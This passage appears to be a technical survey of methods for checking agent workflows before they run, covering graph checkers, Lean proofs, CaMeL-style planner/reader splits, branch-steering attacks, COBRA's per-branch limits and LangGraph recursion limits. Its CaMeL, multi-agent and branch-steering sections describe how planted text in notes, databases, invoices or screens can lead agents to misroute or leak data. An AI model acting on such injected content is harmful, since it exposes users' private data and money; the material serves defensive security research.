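Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each, which they wrote themselves and deliberately seeded with known mistakes. Agentproof found structural defects in five of them. In an email assistant, for example, the node that drafted replies to normal-priority messages had no arrow to the node that sent replies. In a brainstorming workflow, the agents took turns forever because no arrow led to the exit. The test shows that Agentproof can find such mistakes, but not how common they are in real projects.

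Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step. Xavier and colleagues describe some of these findings as arguable, since low-risk work may not need approval. Excluding the arguable cases, they report 75% precision for this check, with one false positive. That implies three clear faults and six arguable cases among the ten.

They also wrote 15 rules covering areas such as privacy and software deployment. All 15 fitted the seven forms, but the paper acknowledges that the same team had designed the forms. To compare the search with testing, they applied the rules to ten random paths through each workflow. The search found every violation of the forbidden and implication rules that the random paths revealed, and one more, a missing review after an email draft, on a path that none of them had taken.

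The checks are fast enough for practical use. The six structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and the largest product in the evaluation had only 24 pairs. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many alarms come from impossible paths. A company would need that number before using the tool, because someone has to investigate every alarm, and people who see too many false ones may start ignoring them.

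### Runs that are not single paths

Xavier and colleagues claim that the search has "no false negatives", meaning that if it finds no violation, no run can break the rule. Their proof is correct for the graph as they define it, but it applies to a real workflow only under certain conditions.

Agentproof must extract the graph correctly. If it misses an arrow, it also misses every path that uses that arrow, and the arrows that LangGraph draws can differ from those it executes. Xavier and colleagues tested extraction on 27 small cases built from stand-ins for the frameworks' objects. Agentproof found every node and arrow, but they had not yet measured its accuracy on varied real projects.

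The graph must also stay the same during the run, or Agentproof has to check it again after each edit.

The proof also depends on each run being a single path. Xavier and colleagues define a run as a sequence of nodes in which an arrow leads from each node to the next. A run with dynamic fan-out doesn't fit this definition. They don't test such a case, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

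The version of the invoice agent in which retries go back to approve satisfies the rule. If the programmer then makes one copy of pay for each invoice, the drawing doesn't change, so every path still contains one payment per approval and the search finds no violation. But a run with 300 invoices makes 300 payment calls after one approval, a violation that the search was supposed to rule out. Agentproof can also apply its rules to events during a run, and there the same rule would report a violation at the second payment.

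The company may have intended one approval to cover 300 payments, but a reviewer who relied on the search would believe this could not happen.

A programmer could fix the search by describing the graph by hand and adding an arrow from pay to itself. The search would then report the path from approve to pay and then to pay again. This works because, under the rule, copies of one step are equivalent to one step that repeats, whatever order the copies run in. It doesn't work as simply if each copy contains several steps, such as check followed by pay. Two copies might run check, check, pay, pay, but an arrow from pay back to check allows only check, pay, check, pay.

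The check that deletes the approval step still works with fan-out. Each copy of pay is triggered by a chain of nodes that goes back to START, and that chain is a path in the drawing. If every path to pay goes through approve, approve ran before any of the copies did. Fan-out therefore weakens guarantees about how often a step runs more than guarantees about which steps must come first.

### Faults that the arrows don't show

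A payment can also repeat in a graph with no retry arrow and no fan-out. Suppose the programmer removes the retry, and after approve the agent runs two branches in parallel. One records the batch in the accounts, which takes one step. The other drafts a notice to the suppliers and then sends it, which takes two. Ordinary LangGraph edges lead from the end of each branch to pay. Each edge triggers pay separately, so pay runs when the accounts branch finishes and again one super-step later, after the notice is sent. Agentproof's rule would pass because every path in the drawing has one payment.

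*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in real projects. In SurfSense, a node ran twice because two separate edges led to it. In NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, four edges made a node run repeatedly. A *barrier* fixes this by making the node wait until all its predecessors have finished.

Their program, APSIS, finds this fault by comparing how far the node's two predecessors are from the start. It reports the node if the distances differ, the predecessors could run in parallel and there is no barrier. Chen and colleagues define two nodes as able to run in parallel only if neither can reach the other. A retry arrow from confirm back to approve would let each branch reach the other, so this rule would no longer catch the fault.

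APSIS works on six frameworks and, like Agentproof, translates each workflow into a common format. It also records how steps and shared data behave, such as whether an input is mandatory and which reducer combines parallel results. It treats every destination of a router as a possible choice. If it can't determine where an arrow leads, it treats the arrow as unsafe, so missing information tends to cause an alarm instead of a missed fault.

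Chen and colleagues collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks and judged that 783 described faults in how a workflow fits together. In about three quarters of these, the arrows looked correct and the fault lay in how a step or a shared field behaved. For testing, they used 135 faulty workflows, each paired with its corrected version:

| Method | Faulty workflows it flagged | Corrected workflows it flagged |
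|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| APSIS, structural rules only | 50% | not reported |
| APSIS, all rules | 84% | 8% |
| Three LLMs asked to review the workflow | 77–88% | 49–67% |

A graph that loads successfully in its framework isn't necessarily sound, and loading isn't evidence that it is, because all 135 faulty workflows loaded successfully. The LLMs (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) found about as many faults as APSIS but raised alarms on roughly half or more of the corrected workflows. Their detection rate fell to 39–44% when Chen and colleagues also required the right category of fault. APSIS missed about one faulty workflow in six, and one in four of those written in LangGraph, so a clean result from it is evidence that a workflow is sound but doesn't guarantee it.

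APSIS also found 36 previously unreported faults in more than 40 active open-source projects. The maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. In one NVIDIA example, an ordinary edge and a router both fired from the same node, which is the same mistake as the forgotten arrow from approve to pay. Another workflow returned its final revision without sending it through the reviewer. In a project called OctoBot, runs stored their identifiers in the same place, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. Deleting the approval step would not reveal this fault, because the wrongly resumed run does pass through an approval, although that approval was meant for another run.

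APSIS looks for twelve known kinds of fault. None of its rules requires an approval before a payment, but developers can add their own rules in its description language. Agentproof checks the rules that a company writes for its own workflow, and it depends more heavily than APSIS on the arrows being complete.

### Proving that each step gets what it needs

A reviewer learns little about inputs from deleting nodes or searching pairs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses inputs using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The paper describes each step by what must be true before it runs (its *preconditions*) and what should be true afterwards (its *postconditions*). Lean then checks that the postconditions of earlier steps establish the preconditions of each later one.

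In one example, a step collects evidence from a research paper and returns a list called "snippets". A later step expects a summary and a list called "passages" with page numbers. No step produces those fields, so the proof fails before anyone runs the workflow. For the invoice agent, the same method could find that the pay step needs an account number that no earlier step writes to the state. It would not show that the number is correct.

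Lean4Agent can also track which information is available to a step. In a bug-fixing workflow, several steps referred to earlier work but started without the conversation history. Wang and colleagues replaced them with steps that keep it, and GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 hard programming problems rose from 52% to 62%.

The proofs depend on an assumption about the model, which Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*. Under this assumption, if a step's preconditions hold, there is some outcome in which its postconditions hold too, though the model may not produce that outcome. Chaining such steps together therefore proves that the workflow can run with every step getting what it needs. That proof remains valid even if the model writes the wrong field name in an actual run. The goal of Agentproof, by contrast, is to prove that something never happens.

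Their experiments fit this interpretation. They tested three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it on the same 50 programming problems. Across five models, the passing workflows solved 58% of the problems on average and the failing ones 43%. The difference is large, but the passing workflows still left about four problems in ten unsolved. With only three workflows in each group, some of the difference may come from other features of those workflows.

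Lean4Agent goes further than Agentproof on inputs but doesn't replace it. The predicates Wang and colleagues describe mostly concern data formats, visible information and the overall plan. The closest one to an approval check requires a coding workflow to test its fix before submitting it. Users can add their own predicates, so they could write one for approvals.

As with extraction in Agentproof, the proof depends on the accuracy of the description it starts from. Writing conditions by hand takes too long, so an LLM writes them from each step's instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 such conditions in 12 workflows and found 36 errors (about 2.5%). Correcting them changed none of the results. But 34 of the errors made conditions too permissive, and in a payment workflow one such condition could let a proof succeed without covering the account number.

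## Plans that list every branch in advance, and untrusted data that chooses among them

Agentproof and APSIS check graphs that a programmer has written. A reviewer can also check a plan written by an agent, if the agent writes the whole plan before it reads any outside data. IPIGuard and ControlValve come close to this, but IPIGuard lets a plan grow during the run, and ControlValve governs only which agent may follow which. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the plan is a complete program that outside data cannot change.

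### A planner that reads only the request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on the *dual-LLM pattern* Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern divides an agent's work between two models. A *privileged* model can use tools but reads only what the user typed. A *quarantined* model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, such as `$email-summary-1`. It can have the program display the summary without reading it.

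Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, retells the CaMeL paper's example of an attack that this split doesn't prevent. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and if somebody has planted text in the notes, it may return a stranger's address. The agent then carries out every step as planned and sends the document to the wrong person.

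CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter carries out the program and keeps track of which values derive from which. For the invoice agent, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
invoices = fetch()
batch = []
for invoice in invoices:
    answer = ask_reader("Does this invoice match its order?",
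                        invoice, allowed=["yes", "no", "missing"])
    if answer == "yes":
        batch.append(invoice)
    elif answer == "missing":
        request_info(invoice)
if batch and approve(batch):
    pay(batch)
```

`ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which must give one of three answers. The interpreter tags each answer as untrusted because it comes from a supplier's invoice. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the inputs with a policy for that tool. A policy for sending email might allow known addresses and require the interpreter to ask the user about any other, so in Bob's case the interpreter would stop before sending to the stranger's address.

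Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users grow tired of too many approval questions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, has trouble managing such rules himself and doubts that ordinary users can. The policies also block legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves CaMeL's success on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for office work, banking and travel.

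### What control-flow integrity guarantees

Even without policies, a CaMeL agent has *control-flow integrity*, a property that security engineers first defined for ordinary programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to agents. An agent has the property if everything it does stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may affect which of the plan's branches the run takes, but it cannot add a branch.

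For the invoice plan, this lets a reviewer know which actions the run can take and in what order. The run can fetch, request information, ask for approval and pay. It cannot issue a refund, whatever a supplier writes in an invoice, and it cannot pay before a person has approved the batch. As with fan-out, the number of invoices determines how often the steps run, so control-flow integrity does not prevent 300 requests for information. Untrusted data can also still affect the steps' inputs. If a supplier fools the quarantined model into answering "yes", a bad invoice enters the batch, and only the person approving the batch can then stop it.

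Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, the steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read. In build-system terms, CaMeL allows selective steps, which choose among listed actions, but not monadic steps, in which the data supplies the command.

Even when the plan is written early, the model that reads untrusted text must be unable to act on it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant with a fixed plan to look up the user's account number, read an email and show a summary. No step in the plan sends data to anyone, but if the model that reads the email also has a tool for fetching web pages, an instruction in the email can lead it to send the account number out in a web address.

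CaMeL prevents this by giving the reading model no tools. Dongol studies another remedy, in which a single model loses its dangerous tools partway through the run. A computer-checked proof shows that if, by its first untrusted read, the agent has permanently given up every tool an injected instruction could call, an attacker who reads its messages learns nothing that the plan itself would not have disclosed. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the attacker does not measure timing. If the agent gives up the tools after the read, an injected call can go through in between. A reviewer can check the order with the same search that Agentproof uses for approvals, by deleting the step that gives up the tools and checking whether the run can still reach a step that reads untrusted text.

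The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. A coordinator asked one agent to fetch data about job applicants from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database changed neither the coordinator's plan nor the database agent's. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treats requests as trusted, and it added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

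On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected agents and 0.2% against agents that each used CaMeL separately. None succeeded when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel from instructions. The difference between the two defenses was small, but it matters for review because if a node in an approved plan is itself an agent, it writes its own plan later, from whatever text reaches it.

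### What the path reveals

Control-flow integrity restricts what an agent does, but an observer can still learn private facts from which path it takes. If a plan looks up an exchange rate on a public website once for every unpaid foreign invoice, the website's owner can count the lookups and learn how many such invoices the company has. The interpreter's input checks don't catch this because the lookups contain no private data.

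*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes this leak and proposes three remedies, but doesn't test them. The first is a strict mode for any loop whose length depends on private data, which requires the user's consent for calls that change something. This mode might not stop the leak in the paper's own example, which repeats a fetch that changes nothing. The second remedy is a cap on the number of rounds. With a cap of ten, the observer can distinguish at most eleven cases, from zero lookups to ten. The third replaces the repeated calls with a single call for the whole list, which hides the count as long as that call doesn't grow with the list.

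Branches can leak private data too, even when they don't run. Suppose a variable called `short_of_cash` starts as true, and one branch sets it to false if the company's balance is above a threshold. When that branch runs, CaMeL tags the variable as private, because the change depended on a private balance. When the branch doesn't run, the tag stays public, but the variable's value still reveals that the balance is low. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, and researchers have known about it in other systems for decades. An outsider can't add such code to the plan, so the planner would have to write it unprompted. A check before the run has an advantage here because it can examine both branches, while a monitor that follows one run tracks only the branch taken.

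Garby and colleagues also point out that the code around CaMeL's interpreter retries failed attempts. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a private value, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it. CaMeL doesn't track the retries, and enough of them could reveal the whole value. Garby and colleagues' own system tracks every value and branch with machine-checked proofs. On the banking tasks, it succeeded about as often as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

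### Plans for an agent that uses a screen

The invoice plan is short because each tool has a clear meaning. *Computer-use agents* instead read a picture of the screen and click and type as a person would. They normally look at the screen before every action, which CaMeL does not allow its planner to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed this with CaMeL-NOVA, whose planner writes branches in advance for everything the screen might show.

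A NOVA plan first asks the quarantined model to describe the screen. It then calls `verify_hypothesis` to compare the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter uses the result to choose a branch that the planner has already written, and the plan clicks or types only after that. The planner never receives the screen's contents.

This requires much longer plans. Foerster and colleagues compared the average plan in three settings:

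| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on a screen, without NOVA | CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Overlap between plans for the same task | 0.393 | 0.001 | 0.044 |

About half of the nodes in a NOVA plan never run, because they are fallbacks for situations that don't arise, but the method depends on them. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work such as editing documents, the NOVA plans solved 58% within three attempts, compared with 18% for the short screen plans.

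The paper's summary claims that NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this figure compares five attempts with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without protection, solved 109 OSWorld tasks in a single attempt at each. CaMeL-NOVA, using the same model to read the screen and a separate planner, solved 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. This measure, pass@5, counts a task as solved if any of five independent attempts succeeds, so it assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked. That is reasonable for changing a font size, but in a payment task a failed attempt may already have moved money. The comparison is also a little unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because the unprotected model might not have solved all 109 tasks again on a second try.

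The other headline figure, an improvement of up to 19% for a small open model, has the same problem. The model scored 24.4% on all of OSWorld in one attempt on its own, and 29.0% in three attempts with CaMeL-NOVA. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as solved by default. With those tasks included, the first attempt with CaMeL-NOVA scored about 22%, slightly below the model on its own.

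Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a Microsoft design in which the planner writes one step at a time and sees only placeholders for most results. Fides solved 67% of the 60 tasks within five attempts, against 65% for CaMeL-NOVA with the same small model, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many. Fides also leaves a reviewer no complete plan to read. Writing every branch in advance made review possible with little loss in success, at least on these tasks.

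### What such a plan asks of a reviewer

According to Foerster and colleagues, one benefit of an explicit plan is that people can inspect or approve it before the run. Their evaluation measures task success and attacks, not how well people review plans. The sizes in the table suggest that review would be hard work. A reviewer would have to read all 213 lines, because nobody knows in advance which half won't run. If the company wants five attempts per task, that becomes more than 1,000 lines.

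GPT-5 wrote one published plan for the request "Browse the natural products database." The plan first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page, with a branch for each and another for anything else. A routine for cookie notices tries four descriptions of the button, with two ways of finding each, and appears again after the search. One branch searches the current website, and another leaves that site and searches the whole web. The request concerned a page on a site that was already open, so a careful reviewer might remove the web search. But the reviewer would need some knowledge of the task to do so, and the web search appears well below the lines about cookies.

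Clicks make this harder. In the plan, a click has a label such as "Accept cookies/consent", which states what the planner intends, and a position that the quarantined model will supply during the run. A program can search the invoice plan for refunds because a refund would need a tool with its own name, but in a screen plan a click on a refund button looks like any other click.

Approving one plan also does little to help a reviewer check the next. When Foerster and colleagues generated three plans for the same task, the plans' sets of possible paths overlapped by about 4%, compared with 39% for AgentDojo plans. A fixed library of routines would help. If every plan called the same cookie routine, a reviewer could read it once and skip it afterwards. NOVA describes such routines in the planner's instructions, but the planner writes them out again for each plan.

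A reviewer's approval also has to specify what it covers. Dongol compares two assistants that read an email and then send a reply the user has approved. In one, the approval allows the next message, whatever it contains. An instruction in the email can use up that approval to send private data, so the user's own reply never goes out. In the other, the approval covers the exact text, so only the message the user read can go out. An attacker who times the messages can still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, but this is a much smaller leak. For the invoice agent, the approval should name the accounts and amounts rather than just "a payment", but a reviewer of the plan can't know those details yet.

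### Untrusted data that chooses an approved branch

In *branch steering*, an attacker changes what the agent reads so that the run takes a branch that is already in the plan and suits the attacker. The attacker adds no instructions or steps. For example, an advertisement might look enough like a cookie notice for the agent to click on it. With the invoice agent, a supplier might word an invoice so that the quarantined model answers "yes" when the right answer is "no". Both attacks leave control-flow integrity intact.

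Each branch that depends on what a model reads is an opportunity for this. An average NOVA plan has 24 of them, so the contingencies that let the agent cope with an unfamiliar screen also give an attacker more to aim at. What the attacker can gain still depends on the plan. Foerster and colleagues list the conditions for different kinds of harm:

| Harm | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The agent visits a site of the attacker's choice | One search for a predictable item, such as a cookie notice |
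| The user's task fails | One search that the attacker can mislead |
| Money moves or a form goes out | A payment or submission in the plan, at least two misreadings that agree with each other, and a logged-in account |
| Private data leaves | A reading step and a sending step in the plan, and a misreading at both |
| An action that is not in the plan | Control-flow integrity rules it out |

A reviewer can use the list to decide where to look. Plans that read private files and later send something deserve most of the attention, since a plan that only browses can do limited damage.

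CaMeL's policies were meant for this kind of interference, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click gives a policy nothing to check. Instead, they tested two other checks. The first compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It flagged six of ten attempts at one kind of attack and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The second gave the screenshot to a different model. It flagged five of the ten attempts and raised false alarms on three of the 17 tasks. A stronger attack, which alters the image itself, got past both.

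### Limits attached to each branch

An agent needs a further property, *data-flow integrity*, to block branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that untrusted data can neither influence which authorised branch runs nor set the security-critical inputs of an action.

Taken literally, this would stop the invoice agent from working, since the invoices have to influence which of them the company pays. Their system, COBRA, does something less strict and more practical. Untrusted data may still select a branch or fill in a value, but only within limits that the planner attached to that branch before the run. It works in four steps:

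1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If a critical value is missing, such as an account number, COBRA asks the user for it now.
2. Ordinary code finds every branch in the program. The planner then adds limits to each one: which sites and tools it may use, and which values it may send.
3. During the run, the quarantined model must return each value in a set format, such as a price or a date. The interpreter uses the value to choose a branch and activates that branch's limits. Limits from an outer branch continue to apply inside an inner one, and permissions end when the run leaves the branch that granted them.
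4. Two gatekeeper programs compare every outgoing web request and tool call with the active limits and block those that don't match.

The last step solves the problem with clicks. A click reveals little, but the web request it causes has an address and named fields. If the limits allow $40 in the price field, the gatekeeper blocks a request with $80.

For the invoice agent, a company might want limits like these:

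| Branch | May contact | May send |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing | The company's mail service | A question, to the supplier's address on file |
| Batch approved | The bank's payment service | Accounts on file, and amounts up to the original order |
| Nothing to pay | Nobody | Nothing |

A supplier who fools the quarantined model can then get at most the ordered amount, paid to the account the company already has on file. A reviewer who reads this table before the run learns a range for each payment's inputs, which no drawing of the graph showed. The table is also far shorter than a NOVA plan.

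To test the design, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks in nine domains, from bank transfers to adjusting a patient's dose. Some tasks appear in several versions, which gives 199 attack cases. Ordinary agents can attempt only 74 of these because they lack features that the rest need.

| System | Attack cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, no fixed plan | 74 | 94.4% |
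| Fixed branching plan, no limits on branches | 74 | 89.5% |
| COBRA with one protection switched off | 199 | 87.6% |
| Complete COBRA | 199 | 0% |

The fixed plan made little difference, because most of these attacks do not need a new step. The standard agent ran on a small, open, seven-billion-parameter model, so its 94.4% may overstate the risk for a stronger model. The third row is the most informative, because it shows that the attacks work once the relevant protection is removed. Every attack succeeded without that protection in the tests of limits on fields, on destinations and on permissions that should have expired.

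Nine cases test whether the agent can be made to do something outside its plan. A fixed plan should prevent this, but the system with a fixed plan and no limits failed 89% of them. The likely explanation is that a planned click can cause an unplanned web request, so the agent can have effects outside the plan even when the program follows it. If so, control-flow integrity guarantees less for an agent that clicks than for one that calls named tools.

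### How much weight the 0% can bear

COBRA and its benchmark come from the same team, and the benchmark defines success in COBRA's terms. An attack succeeds only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so harm done within the limits would not count. This matters because a model writes the limits. If the planner sets a payment ceiling too high, COBRA will enforce the wrong ceiling, and the benchmark would not count a harmful payment below it as a successful attack.

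COBRA's results on four benchmarks by other researchers are reassuring within the same boundaries. Of 1,312 attacks, 1,259 fell within its scope and COBRA stopped them all, but 1,210 of these came from a single benchmark of malicious tool descriptions. COBRA can tell one operation on a site from another only if the user has approved a *sitemap*, a description of the site's operations and their fields. Otherwise, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without sitemaps because they misused the site that the user had sent the agent to, and none succeeded with sitemaps.

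Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them, and its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 website tasks. A person has to review each draft, and the user has to approve it again whenever it changes. Reading sitemaps therefore takes up some of the effort saved in reading plans, although one sitemap serves many plans.

The gatekeepers inspect only web requests and calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Desktop programs can therefore send an email or write to a file without passing either gatekeeper. Some values also never appear in a web request. If a checkout sends only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement may show a different price. COBRA also cannot judge the meaning of free text, so a comment it permits may contain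 anything.

How much task success COBRA gives up also depends on the comparison. On harmless tasks, it kept 97% of the success of the system with a fixed plan and no limits, and it wrongly blocked something in four of 138 harmless cases. But a fixed plan already lowers success considerably. On 361 computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% on its own and 38.8% in both of COBRA's roles. Pairing GPT-5 as planner with the small open model gave 36.8%, compared with 23.5% for the small model alone. COBRA therefore helps companies that would otherwise use a small model, but those already using a strong one lose about a quarter of its successes.

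The attacker in STEER-Bench is also weaker than the one in the NOVA paper. Zingrillo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works but cannot see the plan or adapt to it. Foerster and colleagues assume one who knows the task and the available functions and can roughly predict the plan. Their assumption is reasonable because a website supports a limited number of tasks and planners tend to handle routine situations alike. An attacker who knew the plan still could not break a limit that the gatekeepers enforce, but could more easily find the branch with the loosest limits. STEER-Bench does not measure how loose that branch usually is.

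## Limits on steps, copies and cost

COBRA's limits restrict the destination and size of each payment, but a run could still make a permitted payment many times. Other limits cap the number of steps or copies, the time, or the money spent. With these, a reviewer who knows exactly what each limit counts can work out a worst case before the run, even for a loop that may never end on its own.

### LangGraph's recursion limit

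LangGraph's *recursion limit* caps the number of super-steps in one run, and a run that exceeds it stops with an error. According to LangChain, the default has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4 and was 10,000 from 1.0.6 to 1.1.3. It used to be 25, according to a line of LangGraph's source code quoted in a reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*.

The odd figure of 10,007 probably has a minor technical cause. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.4* list a fix to "avoid recursion limit default sentinel collision". A sentinel is a value with a special meaning. If 10,000 meant that the programmer had not set a limit, a deliberate limit of 10,000 would look the same to LangGraph. Using 10,007 would avoid this confusion in practice, because hardly anyone would choose it.

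The increase in the default limit from 25 to 10,000 super-steps matters much more. A simple agent alternates between calling a model and running tools, so 25 super-steps allow it at most 13 model calls, which is few for a long task. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the default without being stuck in a loop, and suggests passing a higher limit, such as 1,000, after checking for an infinite loop. With the current default, though, a loop whose super-steps take ten seconds each would run for nearly 28 hours before the error stopped it. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* correctly describes the error as preventing infinite loops, but a loop can do a lot in that time.

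A run that finishes its work in the last super-step its recursion limit permits still ends in an error. LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit* runs a graph in which A leads to B and C in parallel, and both lead to D. The graph takes three super-steps, but the run fails with a limit of 3 and succeeds with a limit of 4. LangChain's *How to create and control loops*, a guide to the JavaScript version, sets a limit of 4 on a loop between two nodes, and A, B, A and B all run before the error. A limit of 4 therefore allows four super-steps of work, but a run succeeds only if it needs three or fewer.

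### Eleven payments or 5,002

Suppose the invoice agent has no counter on its payment loop, a person approves the batch, and every payment fails. Fetch, check, route and approve take super-steps 1 to 4. Pay runs in super-step 5 and confirm in 6, then pay runs again in 7, 9, 11 and so on. With a limit of *L* super-steps, one approval allows (*L* − 5)/2 + 1 payment calls, rounded down.

The loop that asks for missing information takes three super-steps per round, and request_info first runs in super-step 4. If a supplier never gives a complete answer, the agent asks (*L* − 4)/3 + 1 times, again rounded down:

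| Recursion limit | Payment calls on one approval | Requests for information |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (old default) | 11 | 8 |
| 1,000 (LangChain's example of a higher limit) | 498 | 333 |
| 10,000 (default from 1.0.6) | 4,998 | 3,333 |
| 10,007 (default from 1.1.4) | 5,002 | 3,335 |

If the payments really fail, the repeated calls cost little. If the bank is slow and `confirm` treats each delay as a failure, every call may move money. For a batch worth $50,000, 11 calls could pay out $550,000, and the 5,002 calls could pay out about $250 million, though the account would presumably run out of money first. A company that upgraded from a version with the old default would have moved from the first worst case to the second without changing its own code.

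With a limit of 25, the run makes its eleventh payment call in super-step 25 and stops before the confirm step, which would need a twenty-sixth, so it ends without checking whether the money moved. The same thing happens with a limit of 10,007 because it is also odd. With a limit of 24, the run would stop after a confirm step instead.

These counts assume that the run never pauses. If approve pauses the run until a person answers, the company's software resumes it with a new call to the graph. The recursion limit is an option of that call, so a reviewer should assume that the count starts again. A limit of 25 would then allow about 12 payment calls after the approval. If the programmer sends retries to approve, each approval would also restart the count, and the limit would no longer cap the length of the whole process.

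The unrolled graph gives a sensible value for the recursion limit. With at most three requests for information and three payment retries, the longest run has 21 super-steps, so a limit of 22 never stops a run whose counters work. If the retry counter breaks, that limit still allows nine payment calls instead of the intended four. The recursion limit is useful as a backup, but each loop also needs its own counter.

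### Finding the limit in force

The drawing of a LangGraph graph doesn't show the recursion limit. A programmer can set it in the code, in the call that starts the run, or through an environment variable, so a reviewer who approves the graph hasn't necessarily approved the limit.

A limit set in the code may also have no effect. LangChain warns that the recursion limit belongs at the top level of the run's configuration, not in the `configurable` section, where programmers put many other options. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf describes a problem with the hosting service. A limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the hosted version still stopped at 25, even after rkauf set the environment variable. Those runs were only too short. A company that had lowered its limit would have had a more serious problem, because its runs could have continued past that limit.

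Requesting a very low limit can result in a high one. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* documents a constant that makes one LangChain package reject any limit below 25 and use the next setting or the default instead. A programmer who chose 22 for the invoice agent would not get 22 in that package. Upgrading a related package can also change the limit. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langchain langchain==1.2.14* reports that version 1.2.14 of LangChain updated the recursion limit for `create_agent`, its ready-made agent. The most reliable check is to deploy a harmless graph with an endless loop, using the same settings, and count the steps it takes before the limit stops it.

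### Copies share a super-step

The recursion limit does not cap the number of copies, because nodes that run in parallel share one super-step. LangChain's guide to loops extends the example so that A leads to B, B leads to C and D in parallel, and both lead back to A. A limit of 4 allows five node runs (A, B, C, D and A again). The guide describes this lap as four super-steps long, although its log shows that the second A belongs to the next lap.

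If a run has at most *L* super-steps and at most *C* tasks in each, a reviewer can bound its total at *L* × *C* tasks. For 300 invoices and a limit of 25 super-steps, the bound is 7,500 tasks. The real maximum for the invoice agent is lower because only check has copies. If information is missing from all 300 invoices in every round, check runs in super-steps 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 23, for a total of eight rounds and 2,400 checks. The current default limit allows 3,336 rounds and 1,000,800 checks. If each check costs one cent, the worst case rises from $24 to $10,008.

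Loops and retries inside the node multiply this again, because LangGraph counts them all as part of one super-step. If each check is itself an agent that makes up to ten model calls, and the program may try a failing check three times, the eight rounds could contain 72,000 model calls. A reviewer can bound the total only if every factor has a maximum.

The multiplication also fails if copies can make more copies. Suppose each copy of a node sends two copies back to that node. The first super-step has one copy, the second has two, and the twenty-fifth has 2^24, or about 16.8 million. Each router creates only two copies at a time, so a limit on each router's list wouldn't help. The programmer needs a limit on the total number of copies in the run.

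In LangGraph, the simplest way to cap the copies of check is to have the router that creates them test the length of the list. The router should raise an error or hand the excess to a later run. If it takes only the first 300 items, it drops the remaining invoices without warning.

### Airflow's limits on copies

Airflow's `max_map_length` setting limits the length of a list to 1,024 by default. If fetch returns 1,025 invoices, Airflow fails the fetch task. Check never starts, and under the default trigger rule neither do route, approve or pay. As a result, the company doesn't process or pay any of the invoices, including the first 1,024.

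Apache Airflow's documentation describes its limit on task mapping in two ways. The guide to task mapping describes it as the maximum number of tasks that `expand` can create. The *Configuration Reference* for version 2.11 describes it as the maximum length of a list that one task can pass on for mapping. The two descriptions agree for a single list but not for a cross product. Two lists of 1,024 items each would exceed the limit under the first description, because they make 1,048,576 tasks, but not under the second.

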